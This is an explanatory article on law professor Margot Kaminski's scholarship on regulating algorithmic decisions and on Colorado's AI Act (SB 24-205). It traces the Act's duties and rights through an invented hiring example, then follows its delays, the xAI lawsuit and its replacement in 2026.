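# Margot Kaminski on the Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) and state regulation of AI

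## Kaminski's account of AI regulation before the Colorado law

Margot Kaminski is a law professor at the University of Colorado who studies how law should govern the decisions that software makes about people. In 2023 Kaminski directed the Privacy Initiative at Silicon Flatirons, the law school's technology policy centre. In May 2024 Colorado enacted Senate Bill 24-205, the "Colorado AI Act" (the 2024 Act), which put duties on companies that build or use AI for important decisions and gave some rights to the people affected by those decisions. The legislature replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect. Kaminski's main articles on the subject, from 2019, 2021 and 2023, predate the Colorado law. They give a general account of what laws of this kind can and cannot do.

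The articles start with companies that use software to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The people they turn down often cannot see how the decision was made, let alone challenge it. Kaminski's *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) reports that as many as nine in ten Fortune 500 companies use some automation to screen or rank job applicants. In 2014 Amazon built a recruitment program and trained it on résumés from a ten-year period in which most successful applicants were men. The team noticed in 2015 that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and penalised graduates of women's colleges, and Amazon decided not to use it. An applicant who saw only their own rejection could not have found this pattern, but the team could because it had access to the whole system.

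### Governing the system and protecting the person

A legislature can regulate decision-making software as a whole, for instance by requiring the company to test it for bias before using it on anyone. Or it can give individuals the right to be told that software played a part, to get reasons for the result, to correct wrong data, and to appeal. American scholars were divided over which approach was better when Kaminski argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) that a workable regime needs both.

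Kaminski begins by sorting the reasons people want to regulate algorithmic decisions into three kinds, which a refused loan can illustrate. Instrumental concerns are about error and bias, such as a bank's score being wrong, or wrong more often for one group than another. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning is legitimate, since even an accurate score may rest on something a lender has no business considering. Dignitary concerns are about people being scored and sorted with no say in the matter, which an applicant may object to however good the score is.

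System-wide testing can do much to address error and bias, but it does much less for an applicant who wants a reason or a hearing. Kaminski holds that only individual rights can fully meet the dignitary and justificatory concerns. Those rights are limited, however, because people must invoke them one at a time, while the fault may lie in a design that affects everyone.

The system-wide regulation Kaminski has in mind is "collaborative governance", in which the state sets broad aims and companies work out much of the detail. This has practical advantages because companies know their own systems, but it also lets them define words like "fairness" to suit themselves. Kaminski therefore argues that collaborative governance will fail without some accountability to the public and to the people affected. Where a law provides little such accountability, individual rights can supply part of the missing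 legitimacy.

Kaminski's working example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, in effect since May 2018. It combines duties on organisations with rights for individuals, and Kaminski expects the two to help each other in some places and interfere with each other in others. They could help each other through the impact assessment, a documented review of a system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2019) proposed that companies use the assessment to produce "multi-layered explanations" of their systems, so that work done to govern the whole system would also serve individuals who ask for reasons.

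### What risk regulation is

By 2023 lawmakers in the United States were mostly building only the system-wide half. They had settled on risk regulation, which requires organisations to identify and reduce likely harms in advance rather than compensate people afterwards. Kaminski treats calling something a risk as a choice with consequences, which she illustrates with a fatal accident.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment, and Uber settled with Herzberg's family. This account treats the accident as a harm, with a victim and someone to blame. Treating it as a risk brings in Uber's earlier decisions. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had fired a growing number of solo operators for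 looking at their phones but had not shortened their shifts, and it had overridden Volvo's automatic braking. Volvo's tests showed that with the braking left on, the car would have avoided the crash 17 times out of 20. Kaminski thinks this longer account is in many ways truer, but describing the accident this way means tacitly accepting that self-driving cars will be on the roads and that some will kill people.

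Risk regulation uses many tools. Some are precautionary, such as bans, licences and supervised trials. A classic American example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which set a zero-tolerance rule for food additives that research showed might cause cancer. Other tools require an organisation to assess and reduce risks. Others apply once a product is in use, including monitoring, recalls, licences that a regulator can revoke and fail-safe modes.

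Kaminski compared how five instruments drew on this stock: the GDPR, the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 (a bill in Congress), a Washington state bill on government use of automated decisions, and the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. All five relied chiefly on assessment and mitigation, with the impact assessment at the centre. None created a true licensing system for AI. Under the EU draft, outside inspectors would check systems that raised safety concerns, but providers of systems that mainly threatened fundamental rights would do their own assessments. Kaminski calls the result risk regulation "lite".

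Of the five, only the GDPR was binding law in 2023. The comparison is therefore good evidence of what drafters were trying to achieve, but it could not yet show how companies would behave under the newer rules.

### Four models under one name

Two laws can both require an "impact assessment" for quite different purposes. Kaminski traces these differences to four older models of risk regulation, each with its own assumptions about who should provide oversight.

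The quantitative model developed in American federal agencies between the 1960s and the 1980s. It rests on the assumption that officials can quantify a harm and weigh it against the benefits of whatever causes it. Officials tend to leave harms that nobody can measure out of the calculation.

The National Environmental Policy Act relies on democratic oversight. It requires the responsible body to publish an environmental impact statement before a project begins, on the assumption that publicity will force a hard look at the dangers. Critics reply that the process only requires disclosure, sets no limit on what the project may do, and happens just once, at the start.

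Britain's Hampton Report of 2005 gave rise to a model for deciding where a regulator should spend its effort. The regulator decides how much risk to tolerate, scores firms or activities as high, medium or low risk, and sends its inspectors accordingly. The model assumes a capable central authority. Kaminski sees the draft EU AI Act as a clear descendant of this model.

Companies use enterprise risk management internally to keep out of trouble. It runs continuously through a product's life and depends on employees feeling able to challenge managers. NIST's framework is an example of this approach.

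These models can conflict. Companies argue that they will look less honestly for problems if they must publish whatever they find, which in enterprise risk management is a reason to keep assessments private. Someone who expects democratic oversight will regard a private assessment as close to worthless. Kaminski suggests that many disputes over AI bills arise because drafters intend one model and critics want another. Kaminski is openly sceptical that companies will reduce risks on the public's behalf without outside scrutiny.

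### Harms that fit badly

Kaminski uses the term "policy baggage" for the problems that risk regulation brings with it from other fields. The biggest problem is measuring harm. A regulator can set a limit for a toxic chemical in water and check whether a factory exceeds it, but cannot measure a loss of dignity or autonomy in a comparable way. Even some concrete privacy harms, such as the risk of future identity theft, are hard to quantify.

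Contested concepts such as discrimination cause a different difficulty. Some American lawyers think that avoiding discrimination means treating everyone the same, while others think that equal treatment of people in unequal positions can keep a disadvantage going. A company told to test its hiring software for fairness has to pick a measure, and so takes a side in that dispute, perhaps without noticing. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "science charade" for policy choices that experts present as technical ones. In Kaminski's example from food safety, regulators who had to translate animal studies of cancer into limits for humans settled on a factor of one hundred, which looked scientific but was largely a judgement about how cautious to be. The draft EU AI Act would have left much of this kind of judgement to private standards bodies.

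Risk analysis can also overlook harms to people who differ from the average, because it works with populations and historically took an adult white man as its standard person. It usually provides no compensation either. Lawsuits might, but the features that make AI seem suited to risk regulation (opaque systems, tangled causes, small injuries spread over many people) also make it hard to sue over. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm alone was not enough to give people standing. Kaminski adds that without lawsuits, regulators lose a way to correct their standards, because court cases reveal errors in them over time.

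This approach reflects what the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin calls a "techno-correctionist" habit. The law aims to fix a system so that people can use it, and rarely addresses whether anyone should use it at all.

Kaminski describes the article as mainly a diagnosis and does not conclude that lawmakers should give up on risk regulation. She briefly discusses two groups of remedies. The first would use more of risk regulation's existing tools: bans, licences that permit a use only under stated conditions, monitoring after release, required kill switches, and thresholds at which a system must shut down. The second would look beyond risk regulation, to individual rights and liability. In the abstract of a 2022 draft, Kaminski also listed design mandates and pointed to the shortage of ways for the public to take part. She is more cautious about participation in the published article, because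 consulting the communities most exposed to AI can burden them with unpaid work.

### A right to contest

Of the individual rights, Kaminski has focused most on the right to challenge a decision. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Jennifer Urban (2021) noted that American proposals concentrated on prevention. They argued for adding a right modelled on due process, the principle that a person is entitled to fair procedure before losing something important. That principle binds the government in American constitutional law, and Kaminski and Urban would also apply it to private companies, at least for decisions with significant effects.

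Their reasons come from due process theory. A challenge can reveal a mistake that the decision-maker missed. It serves the rule of law by making those with power over others answer for how they use it. It also respects people by letting them speak about decisions that affect their own lives, even when those decisions turn out to be right. Kaminski also cites a practical reason from research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people's acceptance of an authority depends heavily on whether they think its procedures are fair.

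A law that says only that people "may contest" a decision leaves almost all the details undecided, so Kaminski and Urban classify designs for contestation along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A rule fixes its content in advance, for example by requiring a lender to answer a complaint within thirty days. A standard leaves its content to be settled later, for example by requiring the lender to give the complaint "fair consideration". The second axis runs from procedure to substance. A procedural right gives the applicant only a hearing, while a substantive right also defines what the applicant is entitled to, and therefore what would make the refusal wrong. Combining the axes gives four archetypes.

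Kaminski and Urban studied four existing schemes to see how such designs work in practice. The American schemes are the notice-and-takedown process for online copyright complaints and the procedure for disputing credit card charges. The European ones are the "right to be forgotten" and the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions. The GDPR right shows how little a right to contest may contain at first. It covers only solely automated decisions, and in 2021, three years after it took effect, regulators had still given no meaningful guidance on what it required.

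The classification matters because a weak design can look generous. People need notice to know that there is anything to contest, and reasons to know what to say. Kaminski and Urban also worry that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily, would tilt a reviewer against the person complaining. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* raises the opposite worry, stating that adding human review even to a simple algorithmic tool tends to produce more mistakes. A statute that merely promises "human review" does not prevent reviewers from approving bad decisions or overturning good ones.

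### The case for prevention

Supporters of risk regulation can fairly ask how many people would use these rights. A challenge takes time, some knowledge of the law and the belief that it might work. Most rejected applicants would rather submit another application. In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, two British scholars of technology law, warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which a right to an explanation gives an illusion of remedy. They had argued in an earlier article, *Slave to the Algorithm?*, that such a right under the GDPR was unlikely to be a complete answer to algorithmic harm. Kaminski recommended that article to American readers in Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, and accepts much of the point. Kaminski's articles do not establish how often people use such rights, and the objection rests on the obstacles to using them rather than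 on data about their use.

Prevention can also address harms that nobody notices. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs and treated them as a measure of need. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of unequal access to care, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were. As Kaminski recounts, this cut the number of Black patients it identified for the programme by more than half. A right to appeal would have done little for them, because they had received no refusal to appeal against, and a patient who checked their own record might have found every figure correct. Exposing the fault took a comparison of thousands of patients, and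 changing what the algorithm predicts would correct it for all of them at once.

This is a strong argument for system-wide duties, and Kaminski makes much the same one, but it is a weaker argument for having only those duties. Another of her examples is NarxCare, software that searches prescription records for signs of opioid abuse and in at least eight states gives each patient an overdose risk score. Critics found that the patients such tools flag as "doctor shoppers" are often cancer patients, who have to see several specialists. Doctors formally make the final decision, but they have reason to fear for their licences if they prescribe against the warning. Better testing might lower the error rate for next year's patients, but a patient in pain today needs someone to look at the file and change the result, even if the tool's average error rate is acceptable.

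Anyone reading an AI statute with these works in mind would want to know:

- Can a regulator forbid a use of AI outright, or does the law assume that every system will go ahead once somebody has assessed it?
- Who decides what counts as discrimination or an acceptable risk: the legislature, an agency, a standards body, or the company itself?
- Who reads the impact assessment, and does anything happen if it is poor?
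- Will people learn that software helped to decide their case, and get reasons specific enough to argue with?
- If they contest the decision, does the law say what would make it wrong, and can the reviewer overturn it?
- When prevention fails, who can sue, and who pays?

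## What the 2024 Act required of companies and gave to individuals

The 2024 Act required companies to examine their AI systems for discrimination, and it gave the people those systems affected rights to notice, reasons and an appeal. Kaminski thinks a workable regime needs both company duties and individual rights. The Act's main duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but no company ever had to comply with them, so the text is the best guide to how the law would have worked.

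In an invented example, a delivery company in Denver with 400 employees buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100. A Denver woman who once spent two years at home with a small child applies to be a dispatcher. The software misreads a date, counts five years out of work, and gives her a score of 41. A recruiter who interviews only people with scores above 60 rejects her. The software got a fact wrong, and it may also mark down career breaks in a way that shuts out more women than men.

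### Which systems counted as high-risk

*Senate Bill 24-205* classified a system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The Act protected "consumers", which it defined as all Colorado residents, so a resident applying for a job qualified.

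The recruiter made the final decision in the Denver case, but that would not have exempted the software from the law. It defined a "substantial factor" as anything an AI system generated that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. A score that determines who gets an interview easily fits that definition.

The Act also excluded technologies such as calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The exclusion for systems meant to perform a "narrow procedural task" had no such condition, and the Act did not define the phrase. Consumer Reports called this a potential loophole, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. A vendor could have argued that sorting applications is procedural. That argument looks weak for software that ranks people, but the attorney general or a court would have had to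 decide.

The Act exempted some organisations because other rules already covered them. These included insurers subject to a separate Colorado insurance statute and banks whose regulators examined them under equivalent AI standards. The Act also exempted systems that a federal agency had approved. A company relying on one of these exemptions had to show that it qualified. Work under contract for the Defense Department was also exempt, unless the system helped to decide on jobs or housing, so the Act still covered a defence contractor's hiring software.

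### The duty of reasonable care

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age, disability or limited proficiency in English.

The word "impact" matters to the Denver applicant because a rule against career breaks could mark down women, even though probably nobody designed the software to do that. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, read the definition as covering such unintended effects as well as deliberate discrimination. They also thought the word "unlawful" might show that the sponsor wanted to clarify existing civil rights law rather than expand it.

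The Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination but did not prohibit it outright, so a company could meet this duty even if it discriminated. Rice and colleagues expected enforcers to ask whether a company's precautions were proportionate, given the circumstances and industry standards.

### What the software vendor owed

The vendor, as developer, had to give the employer documentation on the system's foreseeable uses, known misuses, training data and limitations. The vendor also had to describe how it had tested for discrimination before the sale, and how a person should use and monitor the system. The employer would need much of this for its own impact assessment. A careful reader of the documentation might have noticed if the vendor had never checked how career breaks affected the score.

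The vendor had to tell the public much less, in a posted statement summarising the types of high-risk system it offered and how it managed the risk of discrimination.

Under the Act, a vendor had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer if its own testing showed that a system in use had probably caused discrimination, or if a customer sent a credible report that it had. A problem found at one employer would therefore have been reported to the vendor's other customers, which could have helped people well beyond that employer. Rice and colleagues noted that the duty to act on customers' reports went further than the Connecticut bill on which Colorado modelled its law. Industry objected that vendors are badly placed to find discrimination by their customers.

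None of these provisions required developers to disclose trade secrets. According to NAAG, Consumer Reports thought this protection was too broad.

### What the employer owed

The employer, as deployer, needed a risk management programme that set out the principles, processes and staff it would use to find and reduce discrimination risks. The programme had to be reasonable given the company's size, its systems and data, and a recognised framework. The Act named two such frameworks, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

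The employer also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification. To the extent that the employer reasonably knew the facts, the assessment had to cover:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the kinds of data that went in and the outputs that came out
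- any data the employer had used to customise the system
- the metrics used to evaluate its performance, and its known limitations
- what the employer did to tell people about the system
- monitoring and safeguards after launch

An assessment made after a system was modified also had to state whether the employer had been using the system as its developer intended. One assessment could cover several comparable systems, and an assessment made to comply with another law was acceptable if it was reasonably similar. Separately, the employer had to review each system every year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination. If the employer discovered that a system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

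The Act did not expressly require the employer to finish the first assessment before using the software, and a bad result did not automatically stop its use. *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, an alert from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, notes that Colorado, unlike the EU, banned no uses of AI. An employer that found a serious risk and kept using the software might have breached its duty of care, but the attorney general would have had to make that case.

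The attorney general could require the company to hand over its assessment within 90 days, but Colorado's open records law did not apply to the assessment, and the applicant had no right to a copy. She could read only a statement on the employer's website about which types of system it used, how it managed discrimination risks, and what information it collected.

Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff did not need a risk programme, an impact assessment or a website statement if they used the system as the developer intended and did not train it on their own data. In return, they had to make available to consumers any comparable assessment the developer had given them. Oddly, this meant that an applicant to a firm of 30 people might have been able to read an impact assessment, while an applicant to the Denver company with 400 could not.

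### What the applicant would have received

Before the decision, the employer had to tell the applicant that an AI system would make it or be a substantial factor in it. The employer also had to describe the system in plain language, state its purpose and give her someone to contact. If Colorado's privacy law let her opt out of profiling, the employer had to tell her so.

After rejecting the applicant, the employer owed her a statement of the principal reason or reasons for the decision. The statement had to include how much and in what way the software had contributed, what type of data it had processed, and where the data came from. Its usefulness to her would depend on how precise it was. "Employment history, taken from your application" would tell her very little, while "a five-year gap in employment" would show her the mistake. The duty to give the principal reason suggests that the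 employer owed her the more specific answer, though the Act did not say how specific a reason had to be. If the employer withheld information as a trade secret, it had to tell her and explain the basis for withholding it.

The Act then gave her an opportunity to correct wrong personal data, so she could show that the gap was two years, not five. It did not expressly require the employer to score her again, and the employer might have filled the job by then.

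Correction would not help if two years of experience also gave her a low score. She would then need the last right, an appeal against the decision, with human review where "technically feasible". An employer could refuse an appeal only where it was not in the person's best interest, for example because delay might endanger someone's life. The Act set no deadline for answering an appeal and no test for when a rejection was wrong. In Kaminski and Urban's classification, this is a procedural right in the form of a loose standard.

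Small employers owed applicants these same rights.

### Presumption, defence and penalties

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. Violations were unfair trade practices, with penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to NAAG.

The Act gave companies two protections. The first was a rebuttable presumption that an employer had used reasonable care if it had met its specific duties, such as the programme, the assessments and the notices, and followed any rules the attorney general made. The attorney general could still rebut this with evidence to the contrary. For example, the presumption might not have held if the employer's own review had shown women failing at twice the rate of men and it had done nothing.

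The second was a defence for companies that found and fixed their own violations. The company had to discover the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise had to be following a recognised risk framework. If the Denver employer failed to send notices for three months, caught the lapse in an internal review and began sending them, it could raise the defence but would have to prove that it met the conditions. The Act did not specify whether curing the violation required the employer to go back to the people it had already turned down.

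### Assessments that companies write about themselves

Kaminski seems to have said little or nothing in public about these provisions. Her later articles discuss related laws and general problems, so applying them to the Act requires inference.

Kaminski's earlier warning that companies left to define words like "fairness" may do so to suit themselves applies closely to the impact assessment. The employer, or a contractor it hired, would write the assessment and choose the metrics. It might compare the pass rates of men and women across all jobs, find them about equal, and never look at applicants with career breaks. Rice and colleagues confirmed that the Act prescribed no particular test or audit, and reported that civil society groups worried companies would have too much leeway to declare their own systems non-discriminatory. They also gave the reason for leaving the method open, which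 is that laws that do prescribe an audit have drawn criticism for imposing immature or inappropriate measures.

Keeping assessments from the public answered the companies' argument that publication discourages an honest search for problems. The Act let only the attorney general read them and rewarded companies that caught their own violations. This could work only if the attorney general regularly asked for assessments and had staff able to tell a good one from a poor one. The Act did not require companies to file assessments or the office to read them. Even a weak assessment is more useful to an investigator than none, however. The Goodwin law firm's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the assessment duty among those that the replacement law dropped.

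### The missing voice of affected people

Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe a growing number of laws that give affected groups some say over the systems used on them. They support this participation because affected people know about harms that designers miss, because outside groups can check a regulator that has grown too close to industry, and because the harm often falls on a group while most legal rights belong to individuals.

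Two of their examples come from Colorado. Under the state's facial recognition law, an agency that wants to use the technology must take public comments and hold at least three community meetings. The rules under the Colorado Privacy Act require companies to involve "relevant external parties" in their data protection assessments "where appropriate", and to list those who contributed. The 2024 Act required neither. The Denver employer could have assessed its hiring software every year without speaking to any applicants, and would not have had to record in the assessment whether it had done so.

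The Act's one indirect route to community input was NIST's framework, which it used as a benchmark and which suggests seeking feedback from potentially affected communities. But Kaminski and Malgieri point out that NIST softened this part of the voluntary framework between the draft and the final version. They find similarly soft provisions almost everywhere they look, and attribute them to an "odd alliance" between campaigners, who want communities to have power over technology, including the power to refuse it, and companies and regulators, who see consultation as a way to manage risk. The resulting laws mostly encourage companies to listen and leave the decision with them. In her 2024 essay *Voices In, Voices Out*, Kaminski adds that lawmakers had not worked out, in any of the laws she examined there, how to give affected people the information and expertise they would need to take part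 effectively.

A duty to consult would have had drawbacks. Applicants are scattered, and most want a job rather than a role on a panel. Kaminski and Malgieri acknowledge that groups tire of consultations that change nothing, and that one member cannot speak for a whole community. They prefer to go further than consultation and propose forms of a group right to contest, which would let people jointly challenge a system's output and have the challenge affect its design or even its continued use.

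In the Denver case, such a right might let an organisation act for all the women with career breaks who failed the screen and ask the employer to drop the rule. Under the Act, if forty other women had failed it, each had a separate appeal and no right to learn about the others. Individual rights may also reach the wrong people. Kaminski and Malgieri cite a 2022 article by the research laboratory of France's data protection authority, with a headline that describes the typical complainant as a male graduate in a managerial job.

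### Whether a human reviewer would help

The appeal rested on the hope that a person would catch the software's mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn lawmakers about relying on this, a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from engineers' shorthand for lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into the trap when they add a human to make up for a machine's weaknesses, because the law also has to deal with the new problems that arise when people and machines work together.

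A human was already involved in the decision to reject the Denver applicant. A recruiter looked at her score and rejected her without opening her application. The Act did not require that a different person hear her appeal, that the reviewer read the application before seeing the score, or that the reviewer have the authority to reverse the decision. A conscientious reviewer would probably spot the misread date, because the correct one is in the application. The penalty for career breaks is harder to catch, because a reviewer who also thinks a gap looks bad would see nothing to correct.

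Crootof and colleagues also ask regulators to specify which of many possible roles they want the human to play. A reviewer who is there to find errors needs time, training and data on how the system performs, while one who is there to give the applicant a hearing needs to talk to her. The Act provided for "human review" without specifying the reviewer's role.

The Act did contain some provisions that could have helped strengthen its appeal process. Vendors had to explain how a person should monitor the system, impact assessments had to describe the employer's oversight of it, and the attorney general could make rules to implement the Act. Rules on who reviewed an appeal and what they had to examine could have fixed much of the problem, but the Act would still have lacked a legal test for whether a decision was wrong.

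### Who should be able to sue

If the employer ignored her appeal, the applicant could complain to the attorney general, with no guarantee that the office would act. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the bill's sponsors, presented this as the remedy, saying in WRVO's *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024) that a worker fired by an AI process could ask the office to check whether the process had discriminated. In the same report, Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that unions and civil society groups feared the law did not have "enough teeth".

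The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the Act but wanted people to be able to sue under it. It argued that no agency has the resources to pursue every violation and that industries often capture the agencies meant to regulate them. Illinois and Texas, for example, grant residents similar biometric privacy rights, but Illinois residents can sue and, in EFF's view, are far better protected as a result. EFF gave no figures, but its point about resources is hard to dispute for a law that covered most important decisions about people statewide. Kaminski's argument that court cases expose errors in regulators' standards also supports letting people sue.

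EFF also feared that the presumption of reasonable care would make it harder for individuals to prove discrimination. The Act largely avoided this problem by limiting both the presumption and the defence to actions by the attorney general and leaving existing legal claims intact. The applicant could still have sued for sex discrimination under civil rights law, and the employer could not have invoked the presumption against her. But she could not have sued the employer for skipping its assessment, withholding its reasons or refusing her appeal.

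One reason to leave enforcement to the attorney general is that the law is vague. "Reasonable care" had no settled meaning for hiring software, and a single office that also writes the rules can develop one gradually, without exposing companies to damages while they learn. The office can also demand documents from many companies and find patterns that no single applicant would see. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, described this approach in *Developing a True North for Regulating AI* (2024), his remarks at a Silicon Flatirons privacy conference that September. He said his office had used the cure period in the state's privacy law, which gives companies time to comply after the office raises a problem, to educate companies as well as enforce the law. The office also worked with other states so that companies would not face conflicting demands.

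That approach depends heavily on who holds the office. In the same speech, Weiser questioned whether the new law should impose disclosure duties in advance at all, or rely on review after the fact, as discrimination law usually does. He suggested that the state should not add safeguards if the existing ones were sufficient. An attorney general who decided they were sufficient could have left the Act's duties largely unenforced, and neither the applicant nor anyone acting for her could have sued to enforce them.

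## How the law was delayed, challenged and replaced, 2024 to 2026

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act on May 17, 2024, despite his doubts about it. He sent lawmakers a letter saying that many businesses would find it hard to comply and that state regulation would curtail innovation (The Colorado Sun, 2025). According to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a later lawsuit against the state, Polis also wrote that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He urged the legislature to reconsider that before the law took effect.

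### The attempts to amend it

In June 2024 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who had introduced the bill, jointly promised to revise it. They said they hoped to encourage a national framework and did not want Colorado's law to become one of fifty different state laws. According to the Alamosa Citizen, a task force met for about a year but did not reach a compromise. Rodriguez presented his own amendments, Senate Bill 25-318, only near the end of the 2025 session, and they failed.

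On May 5, 2025, Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three of Colorado's members of Congress asked the legislature to postpone the law until January 2027. This attempt also failed. Simon, in *Colorado’s AI Act*, attributes the failure to a last-minute filibuster by Representative Titone, while The Colorado Sun reported that Rodriguez himself pulled back from the attempt.

Technology companies complained that the law would place an administrative burden on any business that used AI. The Boulder Chamber argued that a growing AI industry could help pay for services the city was at risk of losing, and that the state should fix the law before it did damage. Weiser called the law "really problematic" in August 2025. The history of the Act in xAI's complaint includes many such warnings, but none includes an estimate of the cost of compliance.

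Consumer advocates had heard the argument about innovation before. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) points out that industry groups had used it against much milder proposals, including bills that only required an assessment before a government bought an algorithmic system. That is a fair reason to discount the warnings, but it does not show that they were wrong about Colorado. No company had yet complied with the Act, so neither side had evidence of what it cost or whom it protected.

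### The deal that collapsed in August 2025

Polis called a special session for August 21, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, and put the AI law on its agenda. Rodriguez's new bill would have replaced the Act with simpler disclosure duties and a right to correct personal data. More than 100 companies and organisations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to influence the bill, according to an Axios analysis that Simon cites. By the night of Sunday, August 24, Rodriguez believed he had a deal. He had dropped a requirement to tell rejected people which twenty personal characteristics had most influenced the decision.

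The deal broke down over who would pay when an AI system discriminated. The bill made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so either could have to pay all the damages, however small its share of the blame. The bill originally protected companies in some circumstances, but Simon reports that Rodriguez removed those protections during the Senate debate. Technology companies refused to accept the bill without them. Rodriguez then offered to withdraw the liability clause, but by Monday it was too late.

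Rodriguez replaced the bill's thirteen pages with a delay of the Act's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The House passed the delay by 48 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 3. Rodriguez told the Senate that the technology industry would rather go back to the 2024 Act than accept the compromise. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said only that the deal "fell short". If Rodriguez was right, the companies feared paying for one another's mistakes more than writing impact assessments.

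### Pressure from Washington

Meanwhile, in 2025, House Republicans proposed barring states from enforcing AI regulation for ten years. Members of both parties opposed the idea, and the Senate dropped it in July. Polis had supported the proposal, as Oduro noted, although it would have blocked a law he had signed.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order singled out the Colorado law, which it said might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but this one set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft had also threatened to withhold federal money from Colorado.

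Weiser objected to the threat in a letter to congressional leaders and promised to sue if the administration carried it out. But he also wanted Colorado to rewrite the law, which he wrote had "much room for improvement". He wrote that he would accept federal preemption in most areas if Congress first passed strong protections that state attorneys general could enforce.

### xAI's constitutional claims

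On April 9, 2026, xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver. In its longest argument, which rests on the First Amendment, xAI says that it makes expressive choices when it trains Grok, much as an editor does, and that a duty to guard against discriminatory effects would force it to retrain the model to reflect Colorado's opinions. It also says that users have a right to receive Grok's answers unaltered.

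xAI's argument is easier to accept for a chatbot discussing politics than for software that scores job applicants. The Act's duty of care covered only risks from a system's intended and contracted uses in decisions on matters such as jobs and loans. xAI's consumer terms already forbid using Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about people, but its business terms do not expressly forbid this. xAI's best answer is that both products run on the same model, so a change made for employers could alter what everyone else reads.

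The complaint also relies on the Act's exemption for companies that used AI to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which Colorado did not count as algorithmic discrimination. xAI argues that the state was permitting the unequal treatment it liked and banning the rest, violating both free speech and equal protection. Kaminski had also observed that no fairness test is neutral, but she took this as a reason to watch who chooses the test, while xAI used a similar observation to argue for striking down the law.

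xAI also claims that the Act unlawfully regulates business in other states. The company is incorporated in Nevada, has its headquarters in California and has no office in Colorado, but the Act could apply to it wherever a decision affected a single Colorado resident. It calls terms such as "high-risk" and "historical discrimination" too vague, particularly since the official who enforced the law would also write the rules defining it.

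The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Its complaint alleged that the Act violated equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called the intervention the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI.

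Kaminski does not appear to have commented publicly on the delays, the lawsuit, the federal efforts to preempt the law or its replacement. Her work closest to xAI's claim is *Constructing AI Speech*, a 2024 essay with Meg Leta Jones that predates the suit. It argues that law helps determine what a technology is, rather than simply reacting to it, and that different fields of law may do so differently. Applied to Colorado, this suggests that a hiring score is not inherently speech. A First Amendment lawyer may see the score as an opinion and an employment lawyer may see it as a selection test, and whichever description a judge adopts would largely decide the case.

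### What the court ordered

No judge has ruled on any of these claims. On April 27, 2026, a magistrate judge approved a pause that both sides had requested because the legislature seemed likely to change the law. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, calls the pause a temporary restraining order, while Jenner & Block, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, describes it as an agreement not to enforce the Act against xAI. The Denver Gazette reported that the parties' motion did refer to enforcement against xAI.

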